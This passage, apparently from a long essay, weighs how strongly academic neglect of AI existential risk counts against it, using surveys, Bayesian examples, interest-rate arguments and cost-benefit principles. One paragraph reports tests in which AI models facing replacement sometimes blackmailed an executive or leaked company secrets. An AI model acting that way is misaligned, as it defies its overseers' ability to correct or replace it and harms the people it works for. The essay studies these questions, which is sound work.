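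These opinions were also shallow. A third of the 2016 respondents had thought little or very little about when human-level machines might arrive, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that many respondents made up their answers on the spot. The 2016 respondents put an even chance of machines doing all tasks at 2061 and of machines doing all occupations at 2138, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but by the standards of Alexander's judges, it already was in 2019.

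An estimate of 5 percent that someone makes up in a few seconds is little evidence that the risk is 5 percent. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times apart, depending on how the question was put. The surveys are therefore poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, but they are better evidence about the neglect, because a researcher who has to invent an opinion on the spot has not already examined the question and dismissed it. Evidence from earlier decades is thinner. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 researchers in AI and computer science, and he published the results in *Nature* in 1973 as *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs thought the risk negligible, and most of the others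 thought it substantial. The first group's neglect may have been closer to a considered judgment.

### Incentives, low standards or a failure to submit

Besides incentives, people have offered two other explanations for why universities had so little to do with AI risk. One comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible that funds much of the research on AI risk. In June 2023 he argued that scholars ignore most of the movement's research because they think it falls below academic standards. The research usually appears on blogs and forums, where review comes after publication, from anyone who chooses to comment. When a foundation commissions reviews, the author often learns who the reviewers are, and the reviewers can't block publication. Scholars see very confident claims, including some plainly mistaken ones about their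 own specialties, and stop reading.

The other explanation is that safety researchers chose to avoid academic journals and conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, were busy, and did not want to write them.

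Of the three explanations, Thorstad's would most strengthen the argument from neglect, since scholars who read the arguments for AI risk and found them bad came close to rejecting them. If safety researchers didn't submit their papers to journals, counts of journal articles understate how much work existed, but that doesn't explain why other academics didn't write about the risk.

There is testimony for all three, which partly meets the first of the five tests used on the UFO taboo, that there be evidence apart from the neglect itself. Krueger says most academics until quite recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Thorstad says almost any professor at a leading university would confirm his account, but he did not survey them. Krueger's three reasons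 come from academics themselves, though people don't always know or admit why they avoid something.

Both of the newer explanations have trouble explaining neglect in the twentieth century, when effective altruism, its forums, and a community of safety researchers who could decline to submit papers did not yet exist. Wiener published in one of the world's leading scientific journals, and Good's article appeared in an academic series on computing. If low standards or missing submissions were the main obstacle, these two publications should have started a literature, but they did not.

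Thorstad's explanation is also incomplete for later years. Bad writing about AI risk explains why scholars ignored the writing, but not why they didn't do better work on the question themselves. A cancer biologist who thinks a popular book about tumors is rubbish does not stop studying tumors. A natural addition is that bad work damaged the topic's reputation, as happened with cold fusion, and scholars feared that working on it would damage their own. Thorstad's explanation then becomes an incentive explanation that also accounts for the origin of the stigma. It is still useful because it suggests that defenders of the topic were partly to blame.

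An incentive explanation should also predict which other questions people avoided. After funders cut support for AI in the 1970s and again around 1990 because earlier promises had come to nothing, researchers were wary of any talk about human-level machines, hopeful or alarming. This fits the idea that such talk was bad for a career, but it fits equally well with a lack of data, since nobody could experiment on human-level machines to test either the hopes or the fears. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, supports the second reading. It suggests that the lack of concrete problems may have kept away excellent researchers who already believe that AI safety matters.

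People with little to lose were overrepresented among those who worried early about AI risk, as we would expect if stigma kept others quiet. Russell and Rees were eminent, Tallinn was rich, and Yudkowsky had no academic career to damage. But many AI professors had tenure, and few of them joined in. The 2016 survey was confidential, so fear of colleagues can't explain why 63 percent of respondents thought work on AI risk less valuable than other work. They might have absorbed their field's view of which problems are serious, as people who spend years in a field tend to do, but that influence is slower and vaguer than pressure from a hiring committee.

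Some fields could study AI risk more easily than others. Experiments on advanced systems were impossible, but a philosopher could write a paper about them in a few months. Incentives and lack of data are therefore a better excuse for computer scientists than for philosophers. Submitting papers was also fairly quick. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. He considers that a very long time in AI, but it is not very long for someone who thinks humanity is in danger and wants thousands of academics to help.

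The refusal to submit was itself partly a response to academic rewards. According to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the early community thought universities were not ready to create the field. One commenter argued that the pressure to publish pushes researchers toward current systems and small problems they can finish quickly, and away from the central difficulties. If so, incentives kept academics from working on AI risk and also kept people who worked on it out of academia.

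Academics probably neglected AI risk mostly because the work was poorly rewarded and there was nothing to experiment on, though it is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Low standards and a lack of submissions help explain why the work that did exist after 2000 reached so few professors.

### The boom as a natural experiment

The rewards for working on AI risk have changed enormously, which allows a final test of whether they explain its earlier neglect. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. We would expect this if a lack of money and respect had been keeping researchers away.

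The growth in papers is also what we would expect if researchers were responding to more capable AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 36-fold over three years. Researchers in 2015 had to imagine systems that could write programs and deceive their users, but such systems are now widely available. Money, prestige and capable systems all arrived within a few years of one another, so we can't tell from the growth in papers how much each contributed.

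Hinton's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of incentives. He was eminent enough to have warned about extinction years earlier without harming his career. When he did so in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. That sounds like a response to evidence. But he had also just left Google, and said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, so his incentives changed at about the same time as the evidence.

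Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Russell's center opened in 2016. Yet the count on LessWrong includes only 9 safety papers for 2019. Some money and respectability evidently did not produce a boom on their own, though a narrow count may miss much of the work the grants paid for, and $7 million is small compared with later funding.

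In the same count, 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 had backing from a safety organization or funder that the count tracks, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026. Papers without such backing rose from 4 to 804 and account for about 85 percent of the growth. If the main problem had been that safety researchers weren't submitting their work, most of the growth should have come from them. The tracked funders also can't have paid for most of the growth, although researchers without their grants may still have hoped for a job at an AI company or a widely cited paper.

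The surveys suggest that growing alarm was not the main reason researchers took up AI risk, at least up to 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all three rounds. Meanwhile, the expected date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 14 years earlier, with nearly all of the change between 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to have taken up the question because it had become more pressing, easier to study or better rewarded. Most may have changed their minds about the danger since then, but the published rounds stop in 2023 and would not show it.

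Some of the growth may also be existing work under a new label. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* predicted that a university with an endowed chair in the subject would spend the money on work its professors were already doing and add the word "safety" to its press releases. Saphra and a co-author have joked about the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. They cited free pizza, students' need for advisors and funders' need for people to fund.

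For these reasons the boom is weak evidence that AI risk is important. In the earlier worked example, a reader who started at 20 percent would have gone up to about 56 percent if academics had studied the question while their rewards discouraged it. That calculation no longer applies once the rewards favor the work. Suppose academics now take up 95 percent of important questions that come with money, students and prestige, and 80 percent of unimportant ones. The same reader should then move only to

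(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent. Anyone who dismissed the old neglect because academics follow rewards has to discount the new enthusiasm for the same reason.

Cases where rewards changed while AI capabilities stayed the same would give better evidence of how rewards affect research. A foundation could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant to study AI risk with those who narrowly missed one in the same year. If those who missed out went back to their old subjects, money was a large part of what determined whether researchers worked on AI risk.

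By late 2026 AI developers had published evidence that bears directly on the risk. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), for example, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers by putting them to work in fictional companies. When a model learned that it was about to be replaced, or that the company's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, it sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets to a competitor. The situations were contrived, and Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behavior in real use. But these are observations of how AI systems behave, which nobody could have made when Good was writing, and their weight as evidence doesn't depend on how many professors think the subject is worth studying.

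## What weight neglect keeps, and against which claims

Even if incentives and a lack of data explain much of the academic neglect of AI risk, the neglect is still some evidence against the risk. But how much it counts against people who worry about AI depends heavily on whether they are claiming that a catastrophe is fairly probable, that someone could easily demonstrate the danger, or that useful work on it is possible now.

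### Which claim suffers most

Neglect is the strongest evidence against the claim that the danger is easy to demonstrate. In the earlier model of a researcher's choice, she passed over a speculative question worth 30 units of credit because she had only a 10 percent chance of success. An easy demonstration might give her a 90 percent chance, and the project would then be worth

0.9 × 30 − 1 = 26

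which is more than four times the value of the conventional question. Even if the damage to her reputation rose from 1 unit to 10, the project would be worth 17. Poor rewards therefore can't explain why nobody produced an easy demonstration. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had every reason to produce one, and they offered arguments and thought experiments instead. Before about 2015, the danger was almost certainly hard to demonstrate.

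Neglect is weaker evidence against the claim that useful work is possible. Researchers are fairly good at judging whether they can make progress on a problem, because their careers depend on it. But they mostly judge whether the work will lead to a paper, and some useful work doesn't. Their judgments also go out of date. If researchers in 1995 saw nothing useful to do about AI risk, that is little evidence about what researchers could do in 2026.

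Neglect counts least against the claim that a catastrophe is probable. Seismologists are sure that large earthquakes will strike California, yet hardly any of them work on preventing earthquakes, because they don't know how. Nobody takes this as a sign that California is safe. Similarly, AI researchers who worked on other things still gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of an extremely bad outcome when surveyed.

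Some invented figures show how neglect affects the last two claims together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is serious and, independently, a 20 percent chance that useful work on it is possible. If both are true, academics neglect the question 20 percent of the time. They neglect it 90 percent of the time if the risk is serious but they can do nothing useful, 80 percent if they could do useful work but the risk isn't serious, and 95 percent if neither is true. Neglect then changes the probabilities as follows:

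| Claim | Before neglect | After neglect |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is serious | 20% | 17.1% |
| Useful work is possible | 20% | 15.3% |
| Both | 4% | 0.9% |

Taken separately, the claim that AI risk was serious and the claim that academics could have been reducing it since 1990 each lose less than a quarter of their probability, but the combination loses more than three quarters. An advocate who makes both claims has to explain why academics didn't reduce the risk, while one who says that the risk was serious but nobody knew how to study it has much less to explain.

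### How long, how visible and how cheap to check

A long period of neglect is usually better evidence against a question's importance than a short one. Suppose an important question has a 5 percent chance each year of attracting academics, and an unimportant one has a 1 percent chance. After 10 years of neglect, the likelihood ratio against importance is (0.99 / 0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5. After 30 years, it is about 3.4.

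This assumes that academics get a fresh chance every year. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of a permanent taboo that keeps everyone away whether or not the question matters. The ratio then reaches only 1.43 after 30 years, peaks at about 1.49 after 50, and falls to 1.36 after 100. It falls because, without a taboo, even an unimportant question would probably have attracted somebody by then, so a century of complete silence mostly suggests that there is a taboo.

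Neglect is weaker evidence if the academics had never come across the question. In the worked example, the ratio is 9 for academics whose rewards track importance. If there is an even chance that they have never come across the question, in which case they always neglect it, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7. Before 2015, most computer scientists knew of AI risk from films and novels, but far fewer had read an argument for it, so the question was less visible than its fame suggests.

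Neglect of a risk is stronger evidence against it when researchers could easily investigate it. In 1995, researchers could not have run an experiment on a highly capable AI system, whatever their budget. Today a graduate student can test a commercial model for deceptive behavior in a few days. If academics still ignored AI risk, their neglect would be much stronger evidence against it than it was in 1995.

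### Two silent communities

Computer scientists mostly ignored AI risk, and so did most philosophers, but the philosophers' silence may not be equally strong additional evidence against it.

Suppose each community alone supplies a likelihood ratio of 1.88 against importance, the figure for even odds that rewards suppress study. If their incentives fail independently, the ratios multiply:

1.88 × 1.88 ≈ 3.53

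A reader who started with a 20 percent probability that AI risk is important would then fall to 6.6 percent.

But one taboo might govern both communities, so that rewards suppress study in both or in neither. In that case the reader has to average over those two possibilities:

P(both neglect it | important) = 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

P(both neglect it | unimportant) = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.98² ≈ 0.885

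The ratio is about 2.16, and her probability falls only to 10.4 percent. One community's silence had already lowered it to 11.7 percent. The second community's silence adds little because learning that computer scientists were silent had made her more confident that there was a taboo, which would silence philosophers as well.

Adding more communities that share one taboo doesn't help much. Ten of them give a ratio of about 3.34, which is less than two independent communities give, while ten independent communities would give more than 500. Anyone who cites the silence of many groups therefore needs to show that the groups had different reasons for it. Philosophers and computer scientists have different journals and hiring committees, but both could expect colleagues to laugh at a topic from science fiction, so their combined ratio is probably between 2.16 and 3.53.

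### What normal interest rates show

Financial markets seem to be a better second source of evidence, because traders don't need a referee's approval and can get rich by noticing what professors miss. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen said that real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal" and that "the experts and the markets agree." He was explaining why he did not expect AI to make the economy grow by 20 percent a year or more. He guessed that it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Others have extended the argument to extinction risk.

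In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the reasoning in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the simplest textbook model,

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders become scarce in both cases, and rates rise. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent.

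Some evidence suggests that people do plan this way when their own lives are at stake. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy, but they found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction.

They then ran a fuller version of the model with a forecast that gave transformative AI a 45 percent chance of arriving by 2043. If it arrived, either the economy would grow by 30 percent a year or, if the AI was misaligned, humanity would die out.

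| Assumption | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 2.8% |
| The forecast, with no chance of misalignment | 5.8% |
| The forecast, with a 15% chance of misalignment | 5.9% |
| The forecast, with certain misalignment | 6.3% |
| Actual US rate at the end of 2022 | 1.6% |

Chow and colleagues concluded from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and decisively rejected the idea that it would come within ten. But the predicted rate hardly depends on whether the AI is safe. A low rate is therefore evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, and almost no evidence of how dangerous they think it would be.

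A modest risk of extinction would also barely move the rate. In the simple model, a yearly chance of extinction adds about the same amount to the interest rate. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.17 percent a year, so it would raise the rate by about 0.17 percentage points. The actual 30-year rate rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. Nobody could pick out 0.17 points in a change that large. A 1 percent risk would add only about 0.03 points, though removing it would still be worth a great deal.

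### Later evidence from bond markets

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines how bond prices moved when AI companies released new models, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. If investors thought each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer, interest rates should have risen. Instead, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

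Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and changed little around the other 13. For all 30 releases together, the result is statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side, but not in a window of 30 once Andrews and Farboodi correct for running many tests. They report that a follow-up by Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

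So investors do seem to react to AI news, which weakens the claim that markets show no response to AI, but it is much harder to say what investors believe. On the simplest reading, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here could be human extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. In an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi called these "doom" and "bliss" and showed that, in their model, asset prices cannot be used to tell the two apart, because bonds are useless to their owners in both.

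Falling rates may not mean lower expectations. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on Cowen's own blog, quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi mention that this could happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rose. If economists disagree about which way rates should move, normal rates are weak evidence even about growth.

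Chow and colleagues allowed for some exceptions in the academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). For example, if AI keeps inventing things that people badly want to buy, people may keep saving for them however rich they expect to be. The prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates in that case, provided investors saw it coming.

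### Why markets may not price extinction

Even investors who foresaw extinction might not move prices much, because it is hard to profit from being right about it. A trader who bets that interest rates will rise gains only if other investors come to agree with her in time for her to spend the profits. Chow and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if extinction comes so suddenly that markets never react. They add that she could borrow instead. If she can borrow $10 for a year at zero interest and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, she expects to repay only $5 on average.

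That is a good answer for someone who expects doom next year, but for someone who puts the risk at 5 percent over 30 years, the advantage of borrowing is only about 0.17 percentage points a year. Households and companies usually borrow at rates that exceed the government's by more than that, so borrowing would cost them more than they gained. Some people might keep saving even if the risk were larger, since their savings matter only if they survive.

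Markets, like universities, therefore cannot reward a correct warning of extinction that everyone ignored. Traders and professors have quite different incentives when it comes to lesser disasters and economic growth, so their agreement on those subjects is stronger evidence. For extinction, the lack of a market reaction is not the independent evidence that would lower a reader's estimate from 20 percent to 6.6 percent.

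### People with evidence of their own

An outsider can learn from neglect because experts' choices are some evidence of what they know. A walker who sees that villagers never pick a certain mushroom can infer that it may be poisonous. A mycologist who has identified the mushroom as edible learns very little more from the villagers, because she has examined it herself.

The likelihood ratio she needs takes her own evidence into account:

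P(neglect | unimportant, her evidence) / P(neglect | important, her evidence)

If experts ignored a question only because of facts that someone has already weighed, their neglect gives her no further evidence and should not change her view. If she has studied experiments on recent AI models, she also has evidence that professors in the 1990s could not have had, and their neglect doesn't show how they would have judged it.

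A specialist should still consider whether the researchers who neglected AI risk knew something she doesn't. Price advises people to "keep an eye on peers who are closer to the action" and to consider moving when they do, unless there is good reason to think those peers are missing something. This is sensible advice for most readers, who have neither run experiments nor read many papers about them. They should give more weight than a specialist does to both the old neglect and the recent alarm.

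People who have judged the arguments for themselves can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a skeptic reads the arguments for AI risk, finds them weak, and lowers his probability that it is important from 20 to 10 percent. He then remembers that academics ignored the subject, applies the ratio of 1.88, and gets 5.6 percent. If academics ignored it because they had noticed the same weaknesses, he should have stayed at 10 percent. The further drop is justified only if their neglect reflects something he hasn't already considered.

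He may also have already counted the neglect in his starting probability, if he set it low because no respectable people talk about AI risk. And he shouldn't count journalists, charities and traders as separate evidence if they all decided what to ignore by asking professors. Believers in AI risk make the same mistake when they count an argument for it and then count each friend it persuaded.

### Acting before experts agree

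People often prepare for things they don't expect, as drivers do when they put on a seat belt. Neglect of a danger can be a reason to think it less likely without making it sensible to ignore.

Karnofsky considers a reader who finds the case for transformative AI plausible but wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus like the one on climate change. He gives three reasons not to wait:

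- There may not be time. He compares the arrival of transformative AI to a slow-motion version of COVID-19 with higher stakes, in which every extra year of action is valuable. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and no field of climate science existed, he argues, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for one before cutting emissions.
- Taking a claim seriously may be the best way to find out what is wrong with it. He cites Cunningham's Law, the joke that "the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong answer."
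- A rule of always waiting for consensus would make it nearly impossible to be early on any important issue. If everyone followed it, he isn't sure how any true idea could go from fringe to accepted.

Time pressure is a good reason to act only if early action helps, and that is one of the claims neglect does count against. Karnofsky's appeal to Cunningham's Law has some support from experience. He and his colleagues first tried to test their ideas in conversation with AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague to refute, so they wrote technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. He says the case survived. He recognizes that people who think a subject is silly may turn down such a review, and he hopes wider publicity will get them to respond. *AI 2027* roughly fits this pattern, since its most damaging criticism came after it became famous.

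Karnofsky's objection to waiting for consensus is sound. He recommends asking in which situations one's way of reasoning would fail badly, but people who act on neglected claims should ask this too, because most such claims are false and a person could waste her life on one. Karnofsky partly accepts this. He says the lack of consensus is a good reason to "dig hard" for hidden flaws before accepting the hypothesis, and he objects only to people who have dug, found nothing else wrong, and still dismiss it.

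### High stakes and a low bar

Price, who lost his bets on two cold fusion devices, defends a more general principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas. She argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what will happen if they are wrong. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price calls this the Douglas Doctrine and shortens it to "High stakes/low bar", meaning that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

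In its simplest form, the principle says to investigate a claim if

probability that it is true > cost of investigating / benefit of finding out in time

Price proposed that a 5 percent chance that cold fusion works should be enough to earn it serious attention, a bar he thought generous to his critics. If the same bar applied to AI risk, the reader whose estimate fell from 20 to 6.6 percent would still investigate. A reader who started at 5 percent would end at about 1.5 percent and would not investigate, unless she lowered the bar because extinction is worse than missing a source of energy. Neglect therefore changes what people should do mainly when a claim was already close to the bar.

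One objection is that the principle would justify attention to far too many claims. Anyone can lower the bar for a claim by making the disaster sound bigger, so a crank who predicts the end of the universe would deserve more attention than an engineer who predicts that a bridge will collapse. Price, who shares some of this worry, asks whether science could avoid harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates," and says he isn't sure.

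Investigating neglected claims in stages makes it less expensive to find the true ones. Suppose a full study of each of the earlier 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true, costs $1 million. Studying them all would cost $1 billion, or $100 million for each true claim. But if a day's reading per claim is enough to discard 95 percent of the false claims while keeping 9 of the 10 true ones, only about 59 claims remain. Studying those would cost $59 million, or about $6.5 million for each true claim, plus roughly four years of one person's reading. It is therefore reasonable to set a low bar for spending a day on a claim, but not for spending $1 million on it.

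Staging doesn't stop people from exaggerating the stakes, so claims about a disaster's size need evidence as much as claims about its probability do. The benefit of research also depends on whether anyone could act on the results. A 10 percent chance of a disaster that nobody can prevent may deserve less research than a 1 percent chance of one that people can prevent.

Price's case is strongest where a false alarm does little harm, as he says is true of research on cold fusion. A false alarm about AI would also do little harm if it led only to a few hundred more research papers. It would do far more harm if governments halted AI development and patients went without medicines that AI would have helped to discover. The principle that justifies studying AI risk at a probability of 1 percent may justify a halt only at a much higher probability.
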